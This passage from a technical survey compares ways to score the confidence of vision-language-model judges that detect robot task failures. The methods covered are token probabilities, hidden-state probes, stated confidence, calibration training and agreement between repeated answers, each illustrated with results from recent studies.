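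Structured output can also push token probabilities close to 1. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that token probabilities exceed 0.999 when a text judge answers in JSON. On three Qwen3.5 models, these probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, as Qi and colleagues note, so the user must get a score by asking the model to state one or by asking the question repeatedly. Chen had GPT-6 Astra and the three other frontier models state a probability, while RoboJev's score came from its token probabilities. A difference in AUROC between RoboJev and the others could therefore come from the kind of score as well as from the model.

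Other interfaces return only the twenty most likely tokens. If "failure" is not among them, its probability is at most that of the twentieth token. Because this is only an upper limit, we cannot use it to rank attempts for which "failure" is missing.

Switching to a provider that exposes token probabilities may change the judge's verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* had to use a second provider to get probabilities for gpt-oss-120b, and the two providers' verdicts differed on 22% of cases despite the same prompts and the same named model. A score from one provider therefore can't safely be used as the confidence for another provider's verdicts.

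### VISOR: near-certain and often wrong

In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested token probabilities as a measure of confidence on 1,032 simulated robot videos. The videos showed three vision-language-action policies attempting four tasks, with equal numbers of successes and failures in each task. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash saw the frames in order with the instruction, and had to return a JSON object containing either "Successful" or "Failure" and nothing else. The researchers ran the experiment ten times at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

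The study reports precision (the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded) and recall (the share of successes that the judge accepted). Because the classes are balanced, the miss rate follows from these two. On MoveNear, which has 141 successes and 141 failures, Gemini's precision was 0.561 and its recall 0.730:

- accepted successes: 0.730 × 141 ≈ 103
- all accepted attempts: 103 / 0.561 ≈ 184
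- accepted failures: 184 − 103 = 81
- miss rate: 81 / 141 ≈ 57%

The same calculation gives the other error rates in this table. "Top probability" is the average probability of the verdict the model chose. The last column is the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty (measured as entropy) and the size of its error.

| Judge | Task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Top probability | Correlation |
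|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | MoveNear | 5% | 75% | 0.9789 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | PickUp | 16% | 46% | 0.9865 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | PutIn | 2% | 26% | 0.9942 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | PutOn | 3% | 25% | 0.9865 | 0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | MoveNear | 57% | 27% | 0.9999 | 0.08 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | PickUp | 54% | 16% | 1.0000 | 0.05 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | PutIn | 18% | 35% | 1.0000 | 0.31 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | PutOn | 42% | 13% | 1.0000 | 0.06 |

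GPT-4.1 rejects most MoveNear successes, while Gemini accepts most MoveNear failures. Each is wrong on about 40% of the videos, yet gives its chosen verdict an average probability of 0.98 or more. Gemini often accepted attempts that nearly worked or that used the wrong object, such as a Coca-Cola can when the instruction named Pepsi. The prompt didn't allow written reasoning, so reasoning can't explain these high probabilities unless Gemini reasoned internally before answering.

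The correlations are weak, at most 0.31, but they don't measure exactly how useful uncertainty would be for a failure alarm. The error measure adds 2 points for a wrong verdict on success or failure, and up to 3 more for the distance between the true and predicted quality grades (failure, low, medium, high). A failed attempt that the model calls a high-quality success scores 5, and a high-quality success that it accepts but grades as low scores 2. Even if uncertainty flagged every wrong verdict, the grading errors would weaken the correlation. The uncertainty measure also treats an uncertain "success" and an uncertain "failure" the same, although an alarm should treat them differently. VISOR is good evidence that these two models were overconfident, but it doesn't give the AUROC of their failure scores.

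Saurabh and colleagues left out four open models (LLaVA-Next, SmolVLM2, Qwen and Eagle) because all four answered "Successful" on every video of a 24-video pilot. That was reasonable for a study of verdicts, but such a model may still give that answer a lower probability when the robot fails. TOPReward's results with Qwen3-VL show that an open model's token probabilities can rank attempts well, at least on other videos.

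### Ties that no threshold can separate

Scores squeezed against 0 or 1 cause a specific problem for alarms. Suppose that the 81 failures Gemini accepted on MoveNear all had a failure score that rounds to 0, and so did the 103 successes it accepted. Any threshold above 0 misses all 81. A threshold of 0 raises an alarm on every video. The user can have a miss rate of 0%, with every success flagged, or one of at least 57%, and nothing in between. Flagging a random half of the tied attempts would halve the misses, but a coin does that without a VLM. (VISOR reports averages, so the real number of exact ties is unknown.)

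Some ties between confidence scores come only from rounding. In the common 32-bit number format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.99999994, so failure log-odds of −18 and −25 both give a success probability of exactly 1. Subtracting that from 1 gives a failure probability of 0 in both cases. Keeping the log-odds preserves the order. If an interface returns log-probabilities, the log-odds are the failure verdict's log-probability minus the success verdict's, computed before any conversion or rounding.

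Rescaling can't separate tied scores, and other ways of separating them may not put the attempts in a useful order. If −18 and −25 differ only because of small quirks in the prompt, a threshold between them sorts the attempts more or less at random.

### Probes on hidden states

When the answer token is saturated, the network behind it may still hold usable information. At every layer, the network represents each token as a hidden state, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. To compute the next token's logits, it takes the last layer's hidden state *h* and multiplies it by a stored vector *u* for each token. With one token per verdict, the failure log-odds are

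*L* = (*u*_failure − *u*_success) · *h*

So the token score reads *h* along a single direction, which the model's training fixed for the purpose of predicting words. Information in *h* that lies in other directions has no effect on *L*. A linear probe learns a new direction *w* from labelled examples:

*S* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe is a logistic regression with the hidden state as input. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits one probe per layer, because earlier layers may hold information that never reaches the output.

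To build a probe for robot failures, engineers run each labelled attempt through the VLM with a fixed prompt and save the hidden state at the last position before the answer. They then fit the probe's weights *w* and bias *b*. The label should be whether the attempt failed. Many published probes are instead trained on whether the model's own answer was right, so they output confidence in the verdict, which still needs to be converted into a failure score.

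Overfitting is a serious risk. With 4,000 numbers per hidden state and 200 labelled attempts, a linear probe can normally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. It therefore needs a penalty on large weights, a test on held-out attempts and a separate calibration set.

A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which usually means open weights. The model and prompt must be exactly the ones that produced the verdict, because a shift of one token would pair the label with the wrong hidden state. Gulati and Wunder's software stops if either differs.

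*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) adds a safeguard that discourages its probe from relying on text alone for visual questions. During training, the probe also receives the hidden state that the VLM produces when a blank image replaces the real one. For questions the VLM answered correctly, the training pushes the probe's confidence to be higher with the real image than with the blank one.

### Do probes rank better than answer tokens?

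Gulati and Wunder compared the two kinds of confidence on the same judging pass, in which three open models judged their own solutions to maths problems. The label was whether the solution was correct, which corresponds to whether a robot's attempt succeeded. The probe was a small neural network that read 32 selected parts of the model's attention layers. The table gives AUROC on GSM8K (school-level problems) and MATH (competition-level problems).

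| Judge | Problems | Token score | Probe trained on same set | Probe trained on other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

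When trained on labels from the set it was tested on, the probe outperformed the token score in five of six cases, and it helped most where the token score was weak. When trained on labels from the other set, it did worse than the token score in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and the permitted answer length also differed between the sets, so the new problems may not be the only cause of the decline.

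The probe may have relied partly on surface features. A detector trained on GSM8K using only seven such features, including solution length and digit count, still scored 0.77 to 0.80 on MATH. A robot probe could similarly rely on camera angle or clip length, much as the specialised detectors in FailBench seem to have learned patterns specific to their own datasets.

*You Only Think Once* (2026) tested token probabilities and hidden states on maths problems with diagrams, using VLMs of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each model answered each problem eight times, and the final answer was chosen by vote. Weighting the votes by token probability gained at most 0.6 percentage points over a plain majority vote. Weighting them by a probe on the middle layers' hidden states gained 0.9 to 1.3 points, but that version also cut off repetitive answers, which may account for some of the difference. The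 probe's AUROC rose with model size, from 0.72 to 0.82 to 0.86.

The paper's explanation also applies to robots. If a VLM misreads an angle at the start, the rest of its answer follows from the misreading, and each token gets a high probability because it fits the text so far. A judge that wrongly sees an apple in the bowl would likewise be confident in "success". The middle layers may still reflect how unclear the image was. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) gives related evidence from text judges. Linear probes on hidden states from before the verdict could predict which verdicts would flip when the options were swapped.

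None of these comparisons uses robot failures. A driving monitor has replaced its token scores with a probe. I-FailSense also uses a VLM's internal representations to detect failed manipulation, but its model did no better than chance on FailBench. I-FailSense also fine-tunes the VLM, so this doesn't show that reading hidden states caused the poor result, but it is a reason to test any probe on the robot and cameras it will be used with.

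## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

When an interface returns only text, the user can still ask the model how sure it is. Researchers call the number or phrase that the model writes in its answer "verbalized confidence".

### Ways of asking

There are four common forms, shown here with invented prompts for a robot judge.

| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "Did the robot complete the task? Give a verdict and your confidence from 0 to 100." |
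| Number in a second turn | "You answered 'success'. How likely is that to be correct, from 0 to 100?" |
| Verbal scale | "How likely is it that the robot failed: almost certain, likely, unlikely or no chance?" |
| Probability for each option | "Give the probability of success and the probability of failure." |

The follow-up question can also be asked in a fresh session, to reduce the model's bias towards confirming its earlier answer. Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Uncertainty in Action* with agents playing the video game Minecraft.

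A verbal scale must map phrases to numbers. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and assigns each to a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. A program can then use the middle of each range, so "Almost certain" becomes 0.95. Asking for a probability for each option suits questions with more than two answers, such as which candidate action a robot should take. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, get those probabilities from the option tokens instead of asking the model to state them.

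Many of these prompts ask for confidence in the verdict, which the user must convert into a failure score. "Success, 90%" becomes 0.1, but "success, 30%" becomes 0.7, which contradicts the verdict. The 30% may be a probability of success, which would make failure more likely, or it may only indicate weak support for success. Asking directly for the probability of failure avoids this ambiguity.

### Why the number may not match the judgment

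The model generates a stated confidence such as "90" token by token, like any other text. That procedure does not tie the number to the probability the model assigned to its verdict, or to how often such verdicts are right. The model may write "90" only because confident numbers were common in its training text, or because human raters preferred confident answers.

Early results were mixed. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* recounts that Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the confidence numbers from language models fell between 80 and 100. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro found severe overconfidence in VLMs the same year. But Tian and colleagues had reported in 2023 that, in models fine-tuned on human preferences, stated confidence could be better calibrated than sampling-based estimates of token probabilities.

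Two 2026 studies looked inside models answering text-only questions to find where their stated confidence comes from. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and kept the cases where confidence dropped sharply. By comparing the versions with wrong and correct answers, they traced the high numbers to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections reduced the preference for high numbers over low ones by 74% to 79%.

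Intervening on these components also improved calibration, though the improvement can be misleading. One intervention cut Llama-3.2-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018. A milder one cut ECE only to 0.063 but had a better Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161. The first intervention therefore seems to have lowered ECE partly by making the model's confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

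Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that a model's stated confidence draws partly on information present before the model has to state any. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, and found this information in the hidden state at the line break after the answer. When they transplanted this state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The state also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

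These findings are compatible, because a model may assess its answer usefully and still report too high a number. Inflated numbers may still rank attempts correctly, and an alarm's threshold can be set to allow for the inflation. However, an alarm won't work if the numbers hardly vary.

### Small VLMs and degraded photos

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* found that the confidence Qwen2-VL-2B stated hardly varied. The study tested this model and SmolVLM on 100 food photos, each with four possible labels. Both models judged the original photos and versions with six kinds of degradation, such as blur and glare, at three strengths each, which gave 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions. The stated confidence was a number from 0 to 100 that the model wrote with its answer, and the internal confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens.

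Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones at the strongest level of degradation. The table leaves out rotation, which caused only one error.

| Degradation | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
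| Motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Reduced resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The paper singles out four other conditions as statistically robust evidence that internal confidence is better. Each contains about one wrong answer, so it shows little about how a second error would have scored. The rows for blur and reduced resolution are better evidence because they contain seven and eight errors, and the uncertainty ranges of the two AUROC values don't overlap.

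Internal confidence wasn't much help in severe low light. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but average internal confidence dropped by only 0.057, and average stated confidence was still 0.87. The paper recommends checking image quality before the photo reaches the model, which also seems sensible for a robot in a dim warehouse.

Rescaling the stated numbers with a temperature of 0.5, fitted on undamaged photos, turns a stated 0.90 into 0.99. This matched the model's accuracy on undamaged photos and cut ECE there from 0.090 to 0.002, but in severe low light it made the overconfidence worse and raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

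Whether Qwen2-VL gave a usable confidence number depended heavily on the prompt. Two of the three prompts tried produced none on any of five test photos. The prompt that worked included a sample reply with "Confidence: 85", which may have biased the model's numbers towards 85. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of fifteen attempts. Both are small, older models, and the study doesn't show whether larger ones state their confidence better.

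### Training separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A single confidence number can't show why a model is unsure. A model judging a robot may be unable to see whether the gripper holds a part, or it may see the part clearly but be unsure whether its position counts as success. A second camera view could help with the first problem, and a clearer instruction could help with the second. Yu and colleagues prompted models separately about perception and action. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trained VLMs to make a similar separation.

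Their model describes the image, reasons about it and answers. It then states one confidence for the description and one for the reasoning, each from 0 to 10 and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The harmonic mean combines them:

*c* = 2 × *c*_see × *c*_reason / (*c*_see + *c*_reason)

The lower score dominates. For example, 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning give 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6.

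Training uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that adds three weighted terms:

- 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one
- −(*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise
- −(*c*_see − *v*)², where *v* is an estimate of how reliably the model saw the image

No one had labelled which descriptions were accurate, so Xiao and colleagues computed *v* from the model itself. They hid 80% of the image and measured how much the token probabilities in the description changed. A large change suggests that the description depended on the image. They also measured the average entropy of those tokens, which is low when the model strongly favours particular words. The estimate *v* is the log of the change minus the log of the entropy, rescaled to between 0 and 1. On 1,500 image descriptions, it separated accurate from inaccurate ones imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.746,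 taking another VLM's verdicts as the truth.

On thirteen sets of visual questions, training cut the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. For the 8B model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.764. Before training, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy also rose, from 52% to 73% for the 4B model.

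Splitting the score alone had almost no effect. Compared with an earlier training method that uses a single confidence, it lowered ECE from 0.167 to 0.164 and also lowered AUROC slightly. The gains came when training also used *v*.

Xiao and colleagues then removed the images from one set of questions. The untrained 4B model's average confidence fell only from 0.926 to 0.698, while the trained model's confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218. The test favours the trained model, because its training had already used mostly hidden images. A robot's camera usually does deliver an image, but the decisive detail covers only a few dozen pixels.

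### Does the number follow the model's reasoning?

A model may write "Wait, I should recheck" several times and still state high confidence in a wrong answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is typical, using Qwen3-VL and versions of it trained with VL-Calibration.

They first swapped the model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer for an alternative, and compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores before and after. For the 4B models, the table gives the share of swaps that left these probabilities nearly unchanged (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1). The ranges cover four sets of mathematical questions about images.

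| Replaced part | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The calibrated model's confidence depended less on what it had written. The answer row is especially worrying for a model that judges robots. If the model would state 90% confidence in "success" and also 90% in "failure" for the same video, the number doesn't help show which verdict is right. Engineers can check for this by asking about each verdict in a separate session and seeing whether the two probabilities add up to roughly 1.

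Next, the researchers blocked the model's access to growing portions of its own response. Confidence fell modestly until three quarters of the response was hidden, then rose again when all of it was hidden. They also compared confidence just before and just after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of these hesitations in the untrained model. The trained model's share was 49.0%, but its confidence did not consistently drop either.

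Two differences in the model's confidence, each averaged over ten sets of questions, summarise the problem. The first is its confidence when it can read its own response minus its confidence when it can't. The second is its confidence after a correct passage minus its confidence after the same passage with one error inserted.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Own response visible minus hidden | Correct minus flawed passage |
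|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| with VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| with VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Calibration training greatly improved ECE and AUROC but worsened both measures of reliance on the written response. An inserted error lowered the trained models' confidence by only five to seven percentage points.

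The trained number still depends partly on the evidence. These tests changed what the model had written about the image but left the image in place. When Xiao and colleagues removed the image, confidence dropped sharply. The number seems to depend more on the image and the question than on the model's account of them. Its AUROC of 0.76 shows that it partly separates right answers from wrong ones.

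Yang and colleagues point out that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without checking the particular answer. That can work on a mixture of easy and hard questions. But a robot's hundred attempts to insert the same peg, filmed by the same camera, all look about equally difficult, whether or not the peg goes in. Confidence based on apparent difficulty would barely vary across them. Its AUROC could still look good on a mixture of tasks with different failure rates, so engineers should also measure AUROC within each task.

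### Asking frontier models about hazards before contact

None of these confidence tests used robot failures. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked ten frontier multimodal models for the probability that a robot's planned motion would cause a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object. A probability of 0.5 or more counted as a detection. Each of the 300 questions, drawn from two simulators, gave the current camera views, the robot's state and about a second of upcoming motor commands, with the meaning, units and timing of every value. One hundred of the planned motions were hazardous and 200 were safe.

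The table lists four of the ten frontier models, including the best, alongside other detectors.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safe-Guard, a small network trained on hazards | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on hazards | 91.1% |
| Collision check using exact simulator geometry | 75.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% |

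A balanced accuracy of 73.0% means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate average 27%. The frontier models handled hazards that were explicit in the commands, but mostly missed collisions when the commands were target joint positions for a two-armed robot. On questions about a knife and a hand, their answers depended more on whether a knife was present than on where the hand was. With richer inputs and one example of each type of hazard, the best model reached 81.0%.

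Much of this gap probably comes from the models' difficulty judging the motions. A model that can't predict from joint angles where the robot's arms will go has no good basis for a probability, however it expresses one. The comparison with the trained detectors is also uneven. Safe-Guard and the fine-tuned Qwen model received predicted images of the outcome, and the Qwen model also received the gripper's path drawn on the camera view, while the frontier models received neither. Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't measure how well the stated probabilities rank the motions, or how well the models would do at another threshold.

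Stated probabilities look better when the model can see the outcome. In Chen's tests on finished attempts, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also stated probabilities, and all three had higher balanced accuracy, even on unfamiliar robots.

### When to use a stated number

The main argument for stated confidence is that it works through any interface, takes a single call, and lets the user ask about the exact event of interest, such as a collision in the next second. The user can also ask for separate scores for uncertainty about what the camera shows and uncertainty about what the task requires, though Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs training before separate scores work much better than a single one.

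Stated confidence is coarse, which is a serious drawback for alarms. A scale from 0 to 10 has only eleven values, and if a model nearly always writes 8, 9 or 10, the alarm threshold has very few useful positions, as with saturated token probabilities. Yang and colleagues get a finer score by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the score is 8.3 instead of 9. But this requires access to token probabilities, and a user who has that access can also read the probabilities of the verdict tokens directly.

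The numbers a model writes can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Jeung and colleagues found that models judging robot videos wrote contradictory progress scores when the instructions were reworded. In Minecraft, Yu and colleagues found that the benefit of each way of asking for confidence depended on the complexity of the task and the type of uncertainty, so a prompt that works well for one robot task may not suit another.

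If token probabilities are available, it makes sense to compare them with stated confidence on the same labelled attempts, since neither is reliably better across models. If only text is available, a stated probability of failure is a reasonable starting point. Before setting a threshold, engineers should count how many different values the model uses on their robot's attempts and check whether failures get higher values than successes at the same task. If nearly all the attempts share one or two values, changing the threshold won't help, and engineers need another way to make the score vary between attempts.

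## Agreement between repeated answers

A VLM that reasons before giving a verdict can reach different conclusions about the same video on different runs. The share of runs that end in "failure" can be used as a failure score, without token probabilities or a confidence number stated by the model. Researchers call this method sampling consistency or self-consistency.

### Counting the answers

Send the same video and prompt *m* times, at a temperature above zero so that the model picks its tokens partly at random, and compute

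*S* = (number of "failure" answers) / *m*

Three "failure" answers out of five give a failure score of 0.6. Many papers instead report the share of answers that match the majority. This share measures confidence in the verdict, so the user has to convert it into a failure score.

Let *q* be the probability that one run ends in "failure", which the score *S* estimates. If the model gives its verdict without reasoning, *q* is the token probability of "failure", adjusted for the sampling settings, and reading it directly is faster and less noisy than repeated sampling. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons first, because *S* then estimates the probability of "failure" averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written.

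Sampling settings can hide a model's uncertainty by making unlikely answers rarer. If there are two possible verdict tokens, a "failure" token with a probability of 0.10 is sampled only about 4% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. A top-p limit of 0.8 keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 0.8. With both settings, a "failure" token whose original probability is below about 0.27 is never sampled. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) used these settings for one of its models, Qwen3-VL-32B, which may partly explain why agreement between that model's answers given without reasoning was a weak signal.

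Unreadable answers also need a rule. *UVLM* (2026), a software tool for running VLMs, excludes them from the vote but keeps them in the denominator of the agreement ratio. In a failure score, this would count each unreadable answer as a "success". An alarm should probably count them as failures.

### Five answers or twenty

The score moves in steps of 1/*m*, and its standard error is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*). Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many calls.

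| | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores | 6 | 21 |
| Step between scores | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Standard error when *q* = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of no "failure" answer when *q* = 0.3 | 17% | 0.1% |
| Chance of no "failure" answer when *q* = 0.1 | 59% | 12% |
| Calls for 1,000 attempts | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Five identical answers are weak evidence even of how often the model would give that answer. If all five are "success", the model's probability *q* of answering "failure" could still be as high as 0.45 (the upper 95% limit). After twenty "success" answers in a row, that limit falls to 0.14.

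Welch and colleagues note that the runs are independent, so a server can process them together and the delay need not grow in proportion to *m*. The total number of generated tokens still grows in proportion to *m*, and the increase is largest for models that write long reasoning. *SAFE* (2025), which detects failures of vision-language-action policies, similarly notes that sampling a policy's actions repeatedly may be too slow for a large model that controls a robot in real time.

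### Semantic entropy for descriptions of failures

Counting works for one-word verdicts. If the model describes what happened, ten answers may use ten different wordings for two or three distinct claims. Semantic entropy, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a separate language model. With *p*ₖ as the share of answers in group *k*, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula as

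*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose that five of ten descriptions have the peg stopping above the hole, three have the gripper dropping it, and two have it inserted. Then

*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

If all ten had the same meaning, *H* would be 0. If all ten differed, it would be ln 10 = 2.30.

Semantic entropy can't serve as a failure score by itself, because it is 0 both when ten answers all describe a dropped peg and when ten answers all describe an inserted one. An alarm can instead use the total probability of the groups that describe a failure, which is 0.8 here. The entropy is still useful because it can be split into doubt about whether the robot failed and doubt about how it failed. Merging the two failure groups leaves an entropy of 0.50, which measures the first. The remaining 0.53 measures the second, which matters only for choosing the recovery.

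The grouping takes more computation and introduces its own mistakes. According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. For robots, the comparison model also has to distinguish "the peg is at the hole" from "the peg is in the hole". The description may also contradict the verdict. In an example from *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's reasoning stated that the robot had moved the object successfully, but its answer was "No". Grouping the reasoning and counting the verdicts would give opposite scores in this case.

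### A peg that stops short

Suppose a robot lowers a peg towards a hole and stops two millimetres short, but the gripper hides the gap from the camera. The camera shows the peg lined up, the arm moving down and the jaws opening, and the VLM answers "success" in all twenty runs. The failure score is therefore 0, even though the robot has failed.

More runs would not help. As *m* grows, *S* approaches *q*, which is how often this model answers "failure" for this video. Nothing ties *q* to where the peg is. Agreement measures the stability of an answer, and a stable answer can be wrong. (VISOR's verdicts, many of them wrong, were also stable over ten runs at temperature 0.)

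The peg example is invented, but Navasardyan and colleagues saw similar errors in FailBench. Gemma-4-31B-it judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The researchers did not repeat the question, so we don't know how stable that verdict was. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sampled repeated answers about ambiguous photos that Qwen2.5-VL had misjudged, and divided the photos by how confident the model's internal representation of the image was. Semantic entropy was high only where that representation was uncertain, and where it was confident, the repeated answers mostly agreed on the same mistake.

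Statistically, the twenty answers are independent draws from the model's distribution for this video, so the standard errors above are correct for *q*. They are not twenty independent witnesses to what the peg did, because all of them share one video and one network. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers to the same video, measured across many videos, then *m* answers carry as much information as

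*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five answers are worth 1.7 and twenty are worth 1.9. Quadrupling the cost has bought almost nothing.

### Changing the prompt, the image or the model

Something other than the random choice of tokens has to change if the model is to reconsider the peg.

| What changes between runs | Doubt it can reveal | Effect on the hidden peg |
|---|---|---|
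| Random decoding only | The same input supports several lines of reasoning | None: always "success" |
| Wording of the prompt | The verdict depends on phrasing, or the success criterion is vague | Possible, if one wording asks whether the peg is fully seated |
| Noise added to the image | The verdict rests on fragile visual detail | Unlikely, since the gap is not in the image |
| Other frames or cameras | The evidence shows only at some moments or from some angles | Likely, if one of them shows the gap |
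| The model | The error is peculiar to one model | Possible, if another model doesn't assume success |

Prompts are easy to reword, and Zollo and Zemel used sets of reworded prompts to improve the calibration of robot policies. But rewording can influence the answers more than the visual evidence does. Huy and colleagues found that paraphrasing the question moved a combined image-and-text representation more than four times as far as adding mild noise to the image (an average distance of 0.056 versus 0.012). When they varied both together, the answers grouped more by wording than by image. Disagreement in that case mostly shows that the model is sensitive to prompts, so it is better to vary one thing at a time.

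Adding noise to only the image raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for detecting Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers on ordinary photos from 0.702 to 0.761. Placing the noise on the objects named in the question and answer worked better than placing it elsewhere, which suggests adding noise only to the peg and the hole in the workspace.

When a robot has several cameras, asking a model about each view separately may expose a conflict that it misses when asked about all the views together. In one FailBench clip, grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera's view, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views at once and answered "success".

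Changing the number of frames does not guarantee useful disagreement, though. In the tests by Farooq and colleagues, the models missed nearly all unsafe frames at every history length, so a majority vote over all configurations could have caught at most about 2% of those frames.

Different models don't always make different errors. Voting across models improved FailBench accuracy only slightly, and even after excluding the two detectors that nearly always answer "failure", the remaining eleven were all wrong on 59 clips. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) found that VLM judges of robot rollouts agreed closely on simple tasks and less on tasks that involved contact, stacking or fine positioning, where disagreement is desirable. The study then kept the two of its three judges that agreed most, which reduces noise but could also favour judges with the same bias.

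### How agreement compares with the other scores

Welch and colleagues give the most direct comparison of confidence measures on VLMs. For each visual question, they computed the answer's token probability, a self-check score, and the share of ten sampled answers that matched the majority answer. The self-check score is the token probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether it is confident in its answer, not a number the model states.

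The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures ranking quality by how quickly errors disappear as the least confident answers are discarded. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. ECE here measures the calibration of the model's confidence in its answer.

| Questions | Reasoning | PRR, token | PRR, self-check | PRR, agreement | ECE, token | ECE, self-check | ECE, agreement |
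|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | no | 0.710 | 0.709 | 0.525 | 0.061 | 0.198 | 0.143 |
| Pet breeds | yes | 0.231 | 0.314 | 0.264 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.103 |
| General knowledge | no | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.436 | 0.199 | 0.330 | 0.227 |
| General knowledge | yes | 0.241 | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.270 | 0.382 | 0.217 |
| Expert subjects | no | 0.450 | 0.380 | 0.107 | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Expert subjects | yes | 0.123 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.525 | 0.384 | 0.336 |
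| Visual maths | no | 0.432 | 0.473 | 0.345 | 0.214 | 0.326 | 0.242 |
| Visual maths | yes | 0.219 | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.224 | 0.233 | 0.135 |

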